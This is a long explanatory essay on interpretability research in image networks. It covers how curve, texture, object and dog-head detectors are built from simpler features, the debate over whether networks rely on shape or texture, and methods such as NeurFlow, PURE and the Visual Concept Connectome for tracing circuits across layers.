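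It is harder to establish whether this is true of a real network. Bigger blocks always reconstruct activations more accurately, so the right size can't be chosen by accuracy alone. Fel and colleagues instead counted how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from specifying which parts are active. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 30 of 3,000 directions separately takes about 239 bits. Grouping directions helps only if they really belong together, because otherwise the reconstruction is less accurate. For DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When blocks could have up to 16 directions, they still used only about three on average.

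In InceptionV1, one block responded to curves at every orientation. About 59 percent of its variation followed a pattern that repeats once per full turn, as in the table above. Another 18 percent followed a pattern that repeats twice per turn, so this part was the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by half a turn. In DINOv3, one block covered cabbages and cauliflowers, and images synthesised for points between them changed smoothly from leaves to florets. The strength of another block tracked the brightness of computer-generated objects as a simulated sun moved around them.

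Smooth changes like these are important evidence, because a block of three directions could instead hold three separate features that often appear together. Blocks are also harder to describe than single directions. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so researchers have to find the main lines of variation and then work out what changes along each one.

Cammarata co-wrote this work, which appeared four months before the essay defending single neurons. The two positions are compatible for curves, because a person can correctly read each curve neuron as a detector for one range of angles and still need the whole family to see that the network represents orientation as a continuous quantity.

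## How curves, textures and objects are built from simpler detectors

A direction only adds up what its neurons already detect. For a neuron to respond to a combination and to neither half of it alone, the network has to apply a bias and a ReLU to the sum. Take two detectors, A and B, with an activation of 1 when their pattern is present and 0 when it is absent. The same two inputs can produce quite different detectors in the next layer:

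| A, B | "A and B": ReLU(A + B − 1.5) | "A or B": ReLU(A + B − 0.5) | "A without B": ReLU(A − B − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The "and" and "or" neurons differ only in their bias. In the last column B has a negative weight, so B's activity reduces the neuron's activation, which researchers call inhibition. If one neuron detects A without B and another detects B without A, a neuron in the next layer can add their outputs and respond when exactly one pattern is present. Olah and colleagues report finding "and", "or" and this exclusive "or" among the high-level features of InceptionV1.

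The "and" neuron can respond even when one pattern is missing if the other is very strong, as with the full moon in the example of round and red things. If A reaches 2 while B is absent, the neuron outputs 0.5, the same as when both patterns are present at normal strength.

In a convolutional network the weights also have positions, so a neuron can respond only when its inputs are in the right places. Suppose three earlier neurons detect short lines that rise, stay level or fall from left to right. A neuron that detects arches gives a weight of 1 to a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It gives a weight of −1 to a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right, and has a bias of −2.

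| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arch | rising, +1 | level, +1 | falling, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| valley | falling, −1 | level, +1 | rising, −1 | −3 | 0 |
| straight level line | level, 0 | level, +1 | level, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| arch with its right third hidden | rising, +1 | level, +1 | nothing, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arch and the valley consist of the same three pieces. A neuron that responded to the number of pieces, regardless of their positions, would respond equally to both, and none of the three line detectors distinguishes them either.

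### From edges to circles

InceptionV1 builds its curves in roughly this way, but over several layers. Olah's team sorted the neurons of the early layers into families, and the ones that lead to circles run as follows:

| Layer | Some of its neurons detect |
|---|---|
| first | edges at one angle with one particular side bright |
| second | edges at one angle, whichever side is bright |
| third | short lines and tiny curves |
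| mixed3a | larger curves and small circles |
| mixed3b | curves with a radius of around 60 pixels |
| mixed4a | large circles and spirals |

The second layer adds an edge filter to its mirror image, like the pair of filters in the stripe example, so it responds when either filter does. The later steps depend on position.

The weights between a curve detector in mixed3a and one in mixed3b form a 5×5 grid. When both detectors prefer the same angle, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights along an arc, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small stretches of curve at each point along a larger curve. If the earlier detector prefers the opposite angle, the weights along the same arc are negative. This explains why the lowest values of 3b:379 come from curves facing the opposite way. The curve detectors in mixed3a still respond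 weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, whereas those in mixed3b don't.

The grids are slightly simplified. The network has a small intermediate layer with its own ReLU between the two sets of neurons, and the researchers multiplied that layer's weights into the grids, ignoring the ReLU.

If the later neuron's preferred angle is rotated, the whole pattern of weights rotates with it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show this in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* for four curve detectors oriented 90 degrees apart. They chose these four because their weights were unusually clean. Someone who understands one of the four circuits can work out the others by rotating it.

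A circle detector combines curve detectors of every orientation. It has positive weights to each one at the position where that curve would lie on the circle, so an arch excites it at the top and a valley at the bottom. If those positions are swapped, the same inputs produce a detector for curves that face away from the center. The article on equivariance traces such circuits at several sizes. Detectors for tiny curves in the third layer feed small-circle detectors in mixed3a, and curve detectors in mixed3b feed large-circle detectors in mixed4a.

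*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tests the idea without reading the weights. It describes cutting a network down to the connections that preserve one neuron's response to a chosen set of images. For a circle detector, the images were quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles. The neuron's responses to arcs at different angles depended on separate sets of weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same angle shared one set. We would expect this if the neuron assembles circles from curve detectors at different angles, but probably not if it responded to some overall property of round things.

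### Drawn curves, rotated photographs and a circuit made by hand

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b are probably the most thoroughly tested neurons in any image network. Clear curves are rare in photographs and have no recorded angles, so Cammarata's team measured the neurons' preferences with drawn curves of varying angle and radius. The drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and their responses changed little with colour or with whether the shape was filled in.

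In the drawings, changes in angle or radius that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. So "a curve at this angle" describes the general pattern well but can be badly wrong about a particular drawing.

One side of a corner can line up with part of a curve, and corners did activate the neurons, most strongly when both sides lined up with the curve. The response grew as the team rounded the corners off.

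To see how much of the neuron's activity the description covers, Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches of photographs by eye without seeing their activations. Most patches with high activations showed clear or imperfect curves. But weak activations are far more common, and many of those patches seemed to have no curve. When patches were weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's total output. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which the team found by visualising what had activated the neuron. Even in this model case, much of the weak activity remains unexplained.

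In another test, researchers rotate a photograph that activates one curve detector. As the photograph turns, that detector's activation falls along a bell-shaped curve and the next detector in the family becomes active. This is good evidence that the neurons detect the same feature at different angles, because unrelated neurons wouldn't activate in order.

For the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built the circuit from scratch in *Curve Circuits*, setting the weights of a small network by hand. The network detects edges first, then lines and small curves, and then full curves. It has about 50,000 weights, but setting them mostly meant designing a few patterns that repeat at different angles. The hand-set neurons responded to drawn curves of many radii and angles much as the trained neurons did.

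The rebuilt curve detectors coped less well than the originals with changes in colour and texture. The rebuilt circuit therefore shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but not what else the original circuit does. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They saw no sign in the weights that a second kind of picture would strongly activate the neurons.

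### Curves at angles without a neuron

Only ten detectors cover the full circle, so most curves have orientations between the preferred angles of two detectors. Suppose two neighbouring detectors respond most strongly at 0 and 40 degrees, and the activation of each falls steadily to zero at 40 degrees from its preferred angle.

| Curve | 0° neuron | 40° neuron | Sum | Average angle, weighted by activation |
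|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, full strength | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 10° |
| 10°, half strength | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 10° |
| 25°, full strength | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 25° |

The 0° neuron has the same activation in the last two rows, so both neurons are needed to determine the angle and the strength. With bell-shaped responses the average is only approximate, but the same principle applies. Even the pair can't distinguish two half-strength curves at 0° and 40° in the same place from one full-strength curve at 20°.

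A person can calculate the average, but a later neuron can only add, subtract and apply its ReLU. If it adds the two activations, the sum is 1 for every full-strength curve from 0 to 40 degrees, so it could detect a curve in that range but couldn't distinguish 20 degrees from the other angles. Detecting 20 degrees specifically would take at least one more step, such as comparing the two activations first. A group of neurons can therefore contain information that no single later neuron can extract directly.

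The real family is also uneven, with two large gaps and some smaller ones between its preferred angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for detectors at the missing angles. For mixed3b, the dictionary had eight times as many directions as there were neurons in the part of the layer she studied. Gorton tested the directions with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata's team used. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at angles in the gaps.

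Neurons such as 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different angles, may be part of the explanation. Cammarata's team had noticed that such "double curve" neurons help to cover the gaps. The activity of 3b:359 alone doesn't show which of its two curves is present, but the rest of the layer may. Gorton's autoencoder split the neuron into two directions for single curves and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on activity, the double direction shrank and the single ones grew. Gorton suspected that the double direction was a failure of the autoencoder, which is plausible, but a stronger penalty could also encourage a split that the network doesn't make.

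The missing detectors are among the clearest examples of a shape that a layer represents only through several neurons together. The drawn curves show that InceptionV1 detects curves at certain angles that almost no single neuron covers. But the directions were found from activations alone, which doesn't establish whether the network uses them. Someone could test this by removing one direction and checking whether circles lose part of their outline.

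Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a count. She first trained on one branch of the layer, the group of neurons with 5×5 filters, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. In a later run on the whole layer, even the most concentrated direction had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in that branch. Curves were among the most concentrated features, so others may be spread much more widely.

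Fel and colleagues argue that the gaps are a side effect of dividing a continuous quantity into pieces, whether neurons or autoencoder directions. On this view, no detector was missing at 20 degrees. Their block for curves had parts that repeat once, twice and three times per turn, and the last of these accounts for 12 percent of the variation. The part that repeats twice may explain why some families of neurons in InceptionV1 respond equally to a pattern and to the same pattern turned upside down.

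### Textures as pairings of channels

A curve detector needs its parts in particular places, but the arrangement of parts matters much less for a texture, since gravel is still gravel when its stones change places. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) describes a texture by how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions. This description, called a Gram matrix, is the table *G* of summed products that *Feature Visualization* later used to make its pictures differ. Suppose channel A responds to red and channel B responds to dots, and we have three pictures with four positions each.

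| Picture | A (red) | B (dots) | A with A | B with B | A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red dots, spread out | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| red patches between dots of another colour | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| red dots, all on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each channel totals 2 in every picture, so the totals can't distinguish the first picture from the second. The pairing of channels can distinguish them, because red and dots appear together in only one of them. The first and third pictures have identical tables because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the positions.

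To test the description, Gatys and colleagues generated new textures from it. They ran a photograph of a texture through VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and recorded the Gram matrices of several layers. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to reduce the difference between the two sets of tables. For a layer with *N* channels and *M* positions, the difference is

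*E* = Σ (*G*ᵢⱼ − *Ĝ*ᵢⱼ)² / (4*N*²*M*²)

where *Ĝ* belongs to the new picture. With the lowest layer alone, the result was little better than noise. With layers up to the fourth of the network's five pooling stages, many textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed, as one might expect from a description that discards position. When the researchers used an ordinary photograph instead of a texture, small regions survived and the scene as a whole was scrambled.

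These pictures show that the pairings contain most of what makes a texture look right to a person, but not that VGG-19 uses them to recognise anything. The researchers calculated the products outside the network and chose the new pixels to match them.

Two further results weaken the link between texture synthesis and what the network learned. First, matching only the average activation of each channel in five layers, 1,024 numbers with no pairings between channels, gave interesting textures. Second, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports good textures from a single layer of untrained filters. Gatys and colleagues had concluded that training was crucial because VGG-19 with random weights failed, but the later result shows that training isn't needed if the random filters are in one layer and numerous enough. Success with trained filters is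 therefore weak evidence about what training produced.

The best evidence that pairings could be useful to a network comes from a simple classifier that Gatys and colleagues trained on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. Its top five guesses included the right category 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent for the full network. The category information evidently survives when positions in that layer are lost. But each position depends on a large area of the photograph, so a single position may already capture an arrangement such as an eye above a nose. The classifier was also newly trained, so its success doesn't show what information VGG-19's own later layers use.

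A network could use pairings without calculating any products. The "and" neuron from the first table, applied at each position to A and B, outputs 0.5 twice for the spread-out red dots and nothing for the red patches between dots. Averaging its outputs over the picture then gives a texture detector. Finding a neuron with such weights and cutting one of its two inputs would give direct evidence of this, which synthesis can't provide. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) compares these tables across a number of networks and reports a mismatch with what people perceive.

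### Cars and dog heads

Object detectors use the same means as curve detectors, with larger parts. The car neuron 4c:447 combines windows above, wheels below and a car body. The arithmetic might look like this, with a weight of 1 for each part in its proper place, −1 for windows at the bottom or wheels at the top, and a bias of −2:

| Picture | Windows | Body | Wheels | Sum with bias | Activation |
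|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | top, +1 | +1 | bottom, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| upside-down car | bottom, −1 | +1 | top, −1 | −3 | 0 |
| bicycle | none, 0 | 0 | bottom, +1 | −1 | 0 |

These weights are invented, but researchers can test what they imply with an ordinary photograph of a car. Turning the photograph upside down preserves the car's parts and paintwork, but a neuron that depends on how the parts are arranged should lose most of its activation.

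Dog heads show more clearly that InceptionV1 uses the arrangement of parts as well as their presence. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately before combining them, although Olah and colleagues point out that it could have detected heads in any pose by ignoring where the eyes, snout and fur are. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. Where the two pathways merge, the weights for each extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snout ends up in the same place for both orientations. Part detectors also connect more directly to the later head detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways, so it is uncertain how much these pathways contribute.

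A related pair of neurons responds to a person beside an animal. One neuron has positive weights from human detectors on the left and negative weights from them on the right, and the reverse for dog detectors. The other neuron has the mirror image of these weights. Each detects an arrangement that a human detector or a dog detector alone could not represent.

In later layers, such circuits were hard to read because some neurons seemed to have several meanings. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to trace circuits through directions found by an autoencoder instead. The method switches off one direction, finds what changes most in the next layer, and matches that change to the most similar direction there. One chain ends in a direction for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to respond to dog legs. The chain shows which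 detectors influence which, but not where the legs have to be.

### Do networks rely on texture or overall shape?

A network can contain neurons for whole heads and still base most of its answers on fur. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and others published an influential experiment on this, using pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made the pictures by style transfer, which matches Gram matrices. A network's shape bias is the share of its shape or texture answers that follow the shape:

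shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

When texture and shape indicated different objects, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks detect textures rather than objects.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They note that the "texture" includes contours and parts of objects, and fills the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which could have biased them towards choosing by shape.

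Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. They also found that the result depends on which labels the networks can choose from. With all their labels available, convolutional networks recognised 4 percent of the shapes and 21 percent of the textures on average. With a restricted list, the figures rose to 20 and 30 percent. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias would be 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the restricted list. Such a large difference for the same networks is a serious problem for the measure.

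Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the squares, and disrupted local shape in the same way with a 6×6 grid. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

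| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| Vision transformer trained with CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The older ResNet-50's performance drops most when the squares are small. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each of these squares is about 37 pixels wide, small enough to break up a curve with a radius of 60 pixels. Heavy reliance on local shape would fit with how much of InceptionV1 is devoted to detecting curves, though the experiment didn't include that network.

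However, the treatments weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18 percent of the shape. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy after smoothing, but this is much less impressive than if the filter had removed all the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges between squares. The comparison between shape and texture is therefore shaky, but the comparison between people and networks is firmer because both saw the same pictures. People coped with small squares almost three times as well as the older ResNet-50, and modern training closed most of that gap without changing the architecture.

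The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on texture when trained on aerial photographs and more on colour when trained on medical images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks rely more on shape when their training imitates how human sight develops. The paper measures shape bias with the disputed ratio, so that part of its evidence has the same weakness.

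Kim, Lee and colleagues' replacement for the old test uses 6,000 source images from 20 categories, half of them recognisable by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as brain coral. It scores each cue separately, by how high the right label ranks among all the network's labels. Human raters agreed far more often about what these pictures showed than about the old set. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet put the right label first for 46 percent of shapes and 63 percent of textures, so they can clearly use both cues. The difference between the two figures doesn't reliably measure preference, because the shapes and textures come from different categories.

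Of these scores, the one in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) best isolates the arrangement of parts, though not as neatly as the arch and the valley did. It uses picture puzzles in which the same 16 squares form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it recognises both objects, so guessing among the nine categories would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

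Across 86 networks, scores ranged from near zero to near the human level. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs solved 23.6 percent of the pairs. Another of the same size, trained on captioned images by a method called SigLIP, solved 77.8 percent, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Training methods that raise the older measure of shape bias did little to raise this score, so much of what they improved may have been resistance to misleading texture. However, the puzzles look like paintings, so a network trained on varied images from the web may have an advantage with that style, regardless of how it processes shape.

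The researchers also looked for where in the network the arrangement is used. In DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer that solved 61.1 percent of the pairs, they limited which patches could exchange information through attention. The score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on neighbours one or two steps away, most of all in the middle layers. It hardly changed when they blocked the neighbours and left the distant patches.

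## Tracing groups of neurons from layer to layer

Olah's team worked out the curve and dog-head circuits of InceptionV1 largely by reading weights, which takes expert time for every neuron. Newer methods automate the search for circuits, the sets of neurons and connections that compute something together. Many of these methods link groups of neurons, or directions in activation space, because a diagram of links between single neurons soon becomes unreadable if a layer represents an object through several neurons at once. They then measure how strongly one group or direction affects another.

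*NeurFlow* applies a method of the same name to ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The method produces one tree diagram for each ImageNet category. The root is the output neuron for the category, and the branches lead back through groups of neurons in progressively earlier layers.

### Core neurons

The method collects the photographs that the network assigns to the category and cuts them into patches. From each photograph it takes the whole picture and windows that are half or a quarter of its width and height, with neighbouring windows of the same size overlapping by half. That makes 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches per photograph and about 2,500 per category. The 50 patches that activate neuron *a* most strongly form the set *V*ₐ, which NeurFlow treats as the neuron's concept.

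It then looks for the neurons in the previous layer that matter most to *a*. Removing a set *S* of these changes the activations of *a*, so a different 50 patches may come out on top. Call the new set *V*ₐ(*S*). The core neurons of *a* are the set whose removal leaves the fewest of the original patches in place:

core(*a*) = arg min |*V*ₐ ∩ *V*ₐ(*S*)|, over sets *S* of at most τ neurons

The researchers usually set τ to 16. A layer of 1,024 neurons has about 6 × 10³⁴ possible sets of 16, far too many to try. NeurFlow therefore scores each earlier neuron separately and takes the 16 with the highest absolute scores.

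The scores come from integrated gradients, a method for dividing an output among the inputs that produced it. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and a ReLU can make it jump from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients raises the inputs from zero to their actual values in small steps, 50 in this case, and averages the gradient along the way. The score of an earlier neuron *i* with activation *x*ᵢ is

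*T*(*a*, *i*) = Σ *x*ᵢ × (average of ∂*a*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path), summed over the patches and positions

Suppose *a* = ReLU(A + B − 3), where A is 4 and B is 2, so *a* is 3. As A and B grow in proportion from zero to these values, *a* stays at zero for the first half of the path and has a gradient of 1 for the second half, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying each input by this average gives scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, which add up to the activation.

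### From neurons to groups

The 50 patches for one neuron may show several things. NeurFlow describes each patch by the average activation of every neuron in the previous layer, then clusters patches with similar descriptions into "semantic groups". A neuron that responds to apples and sports scenes should get one for each. Different earlier neurons may be responsible for the apples and for the sports scenes, so NeurFlow calculates the scores separately. The link from core neuron *i* to semantic group *j* of neuron *a* has the weight

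*w*(*a*, *i*, *j*) = *T*(*a*, *i*, *j*) / Σ |*T*(*a*, *s*, *j*)|, summed over all core neurons *s*

If three core neurons score 6, 3 and −1 on the apple patches, their links have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1.

The method then groups the neurons with another round of clustering. It averages the descriptions within each semantic group and clusters these averages across all the core neurons of a layer. Two neurons are grouped together if a semantic group from each falls in the same cluster. They don't need to share any patches, and a neuron can belong to more than one group of neurons.

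The weight between an earlier group *G* and a later group *H* is the sum of the links between their neurons:

*W*(*G*, *H*) = Σ *w*(*h*, *g*, *j*ₕ), summed over *g* in *G* and *h* in *H*

where *j*ₕ is the semantic group that placed neuron *h* in *H*. In the apple example, a group made up of the first two core neurons has a weight of 0.9. A large group can therefore have a stronger link than a small one even if each of its neurons contributes less.

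### The circuit for "bee"

In the last block of ResNet-50, NeurFlow found three groups of neurons for the category "bee". The image patches for these groups show pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Younghyun Kim and others had already suggested in 2024 that this network relies on petals to recognise bees, because flower words often appeared in captions of the pictures it labelled "bee". Captions can't show whether the petals influenced the label.

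To measure how strongly a group responds to a picture, the researchers divide each neuron's activation by its highest value and take the geometric mean of the results, *r*₁ to *r*₅, for the five neurons closest to the group's centre:

*M* = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄ × *r*₅)^(1/5)

If four neurons are at 0.8 and the fifth is at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.64 but *M* is only 0.33. If any neuron is at zero, *M* is zero. *M* is therefore a graded measure of joint activation, which FALCON tests with a fixed threshold.

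Most pictures that ResNet-50 wrongly labelled "bee" scored high for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers set the neurons in the petal and green-background groups to zero, the probabilities changed drastically and the label was no longer "bee". Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The pictures whose "bee" output fell most also contained the matching feature, which is some evidence that the groups respond to petals and greenery. Random neurons are a weak comparison, though, because removing any neurons that push the network towards "bee" will change the label, whatever those neurons detect. Editing the petals out of the photographs would test the description more directly.

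NeurFlow can also label its diagrams automatically. For "great white shark", the researchers showed GPT-4o the patches for one group and for the earlier groups most strongly linked to it, then asked how the earlier features combine. They judged its answers correct but gave no error rate. The prompt allowed GPT-4o to ignore outliers, so its labels could miss a second subject among a group's patches.

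### How well core neurons hold up

In tests on 50 target neurons with three values of τ, removing the core neurons nearly always changed the top patches more than removing a random set of the same size. Random sets are a weak baseline because most neurons in a large layer barely affect any given target. A stronger baseline is to remove the neurons with the largest weights to the target, a rule that comes from the hand-traced circuits. Compared with this baseline, removing NeurFlow's core neurons displaced 8.2 percentage points more of the patches in ResNet-50, or about four out of 50, and 1.3 points more in GoogLeNet, or less than one out of 50.

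The effects on the network's answers are larger. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the core neurons reduced accuracy on the category to nearly zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy far better than keeping only random ones. Adding 50 percent more neurons made almost no difference in ResNet-50, but in the hardest test it improved GoogLeNet's performance by 25 percent at one layer, so 16 core neurons per target aren't always enough.

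### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, divide single neurons instead of merging several. They assume that each subject of a polysemantic neuron reaches it through different earlier neurons. For each of the 100 images that most activate neuron *k*, they multiply the activation *A*ᵢ of every neuron in the previous layer by its gradient:

*R*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ × ∂*A*ₖ/∂*A*ᵢ

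The list of products describes what drove the neuron on that image. The 100 lists are clustered, usually into two sets, and each set defines a "virtual neuron". A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose average list is closest to the image's own list.

O'Mahony and colleagues, who split neurons earlier, had clustered the layer's activations. An invented neuron that adds a fur detector and a letter detector, and gives a grass detector no weight, shows why the products can work better:

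| Image | Fur, letters, grass | Products |
|---|---|---|
| dog on grass | 5, 0, 8 | 5, 0, 0 |
| dog indoors | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| sign on grass | 0, 5, 8 | 0, 5, 0 |

The activations for the dog on grass are closer to those for the sign (a distance of 7.1) than to those for the other dog (8). The products leave out the grass, so they are identical for the two dogs.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the idea on the last feature layer of three ResNets, using CLIP to measure how similar the cropped images in each cluster were. Their clusters were more coherent than those based on activations and nearly as coherent as those DINOv2 produced from the crops themselves. One neuron's crops split neatly into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

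Splitting helped most of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons only a little, although a few hundred gained clearly. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most of the neurons are fairly monosemantic, a far more favourable picture than in Kalibhat and colleagues' abstract. Their analysis covers only the 100 images that activate each neuron most strongly, so it doesn't show what the neurons do at moderate activations.

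### Links between directions

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis studied groups of neurons instead of single neurons. Their method divides photographs of one category into regions where a late layer's activations are similar, then subdivides those regions using the layer before, and continues towards the input. Within each layer, it clusters the regions from all the photographs and treats each cluster's average activation vector as a concept.

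To link an earlier concept to a later one, the method trains a linear classifier to tell the earlier concept's regions from random images, which gives a direction in the earlier layer. It then takes every region of the later concept and checks whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's average:

link = regions where the step helps / all regions of the later concept

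A link of 0.9 means that the step helped in 90 percent of the regions, even if only slightly. The link therefore measures how consistent an influence is, so a weak but reliable influence can outrank a strong one that occurs less often.

In GoogLeNet, the diagram for "jay" ends with separate concepts for blue jays and other jays, plus two for backgrounds. A diagram can also help explain an error. When ResNet-50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the wheels and handlebars matched concepts from the tricycle diagram, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards.

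Across ten categories and three architectures, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two in the last layer. Kowal and colleagues found that suppressing one concept in each of four layers reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. Concepts with stronger paths to the output tended to come from regions that raised the output for the category. A diagram of four layers takes about 15 minutes to make, while a diagram of every layer takes 36 hours.

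Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, return to tracing neurons, starting from a single photograph. They pick neurons for which the photograph ranks in the top 1 percent of all images by activation, and trace each one forward. They add a later neuron to the circuit if its activation drops sharply when they switch off the earlier neuron, and if the two share more of their top-activating images than average. A picture of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

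Switching off the circuits lowered ResNet-50's average output for the category from 17.2 to 6.4, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 15.7. Since the circuits start from unusually active neurons, a comparison with other highly active neurons would have been fairer. In a user study of 33 people, 70 percent thought these circuits captured more meaningful and varied concepts than Kowal and colleagues' diagrams.

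The word "group" thus covers quite different things:

| Method | What it groups | What holds a group together |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow | neurons in one layer | similar top patches |
| PURE | top images of one neuron | the same earlier neurons drive them |
| Visual Concept Connectome | regions of photographs | similar activations across the layer |
| Granular Concept Circuits | neurons in successive layers | dependence and shared top images |

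These differences affect how researchers can run experiments. They can switch off one of NeurFlow's groups, although this also removes whatever else its neurons do. PURE's virtual neurons share one real neuron, so removing only its response to orcas would require intervening on the inputs that carry that response. Kowal and colleagues' concepts usually involve many neurons at once, and researchers who have identified a concept still don't know which neurons to examine.

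### Vision transformers

Most of the circuits recently found in vision transformers connect directions from learned dictionaries. Kim and colleagues traced how the directions their autoencoder found influence one another. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contains directions for green in the early layers, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8 and Granny Smiths from layer 9. Another circuit builds curves from lines and lines from contrasts in colour, much as InceptionV1 does. The method averages each direction over all patches, so it can't show whether a feature has to be in a particular place.

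The circuit for "freight car" included a direction for graffiti. Kim and colleagues removed directions like this in seven categories for which networks are known to rely on misleading features. The average AUC for distinguishing real examples from pictures that showed only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. The researchers identified the directions for each category from the circuit of a single photograph, so the directions evidently represent something that recurs across the category.

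In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) study how CLIP recognises icons for ideas that have no visual appearance, such as "angry". They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Colours and simple shapes dominate the early layers of their circuits, and objects such as fire make up a larger share of the later layers. Human judges saw a specific relation to the target idea in 74.6 percent of the strong links, compared with 22.9 percent when the researchers mismatched concept and target. Adding strong noise to the directions that carry half of a circuit's influence cut the probability of the right label to about a seventh.

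However, these units only approximate the network. The circuits nearly restored the original output only when combined with another 3 to 4 percent of highly active directions from outside. Ding and colleagues also let 1,024 directions be active at once in a layer whose vectors have 768 numbers, so the description is not very compact. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that transcoders can replace the late layers with little loss, but that performance degrades when they replace every layer for every patch.

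### What the top patches leave out

NeurFlow draws its patches only from pictures that the network assigns to one category. In a circuit for "tabby cat", neuron 4e:55 would probably look like a plain cat detector, because the probe set contains few of the cars it also responds to. That may be enough to explain how the network recognises tabbies, but groups that look coherent within one category are weak evidence that their neurons are coherent in general. Ding and colleagues' labels are limited in a similar way, because they include only concepts present in the picture. A direction for both red things and circles gets the label "red" when the picture contains no circle.

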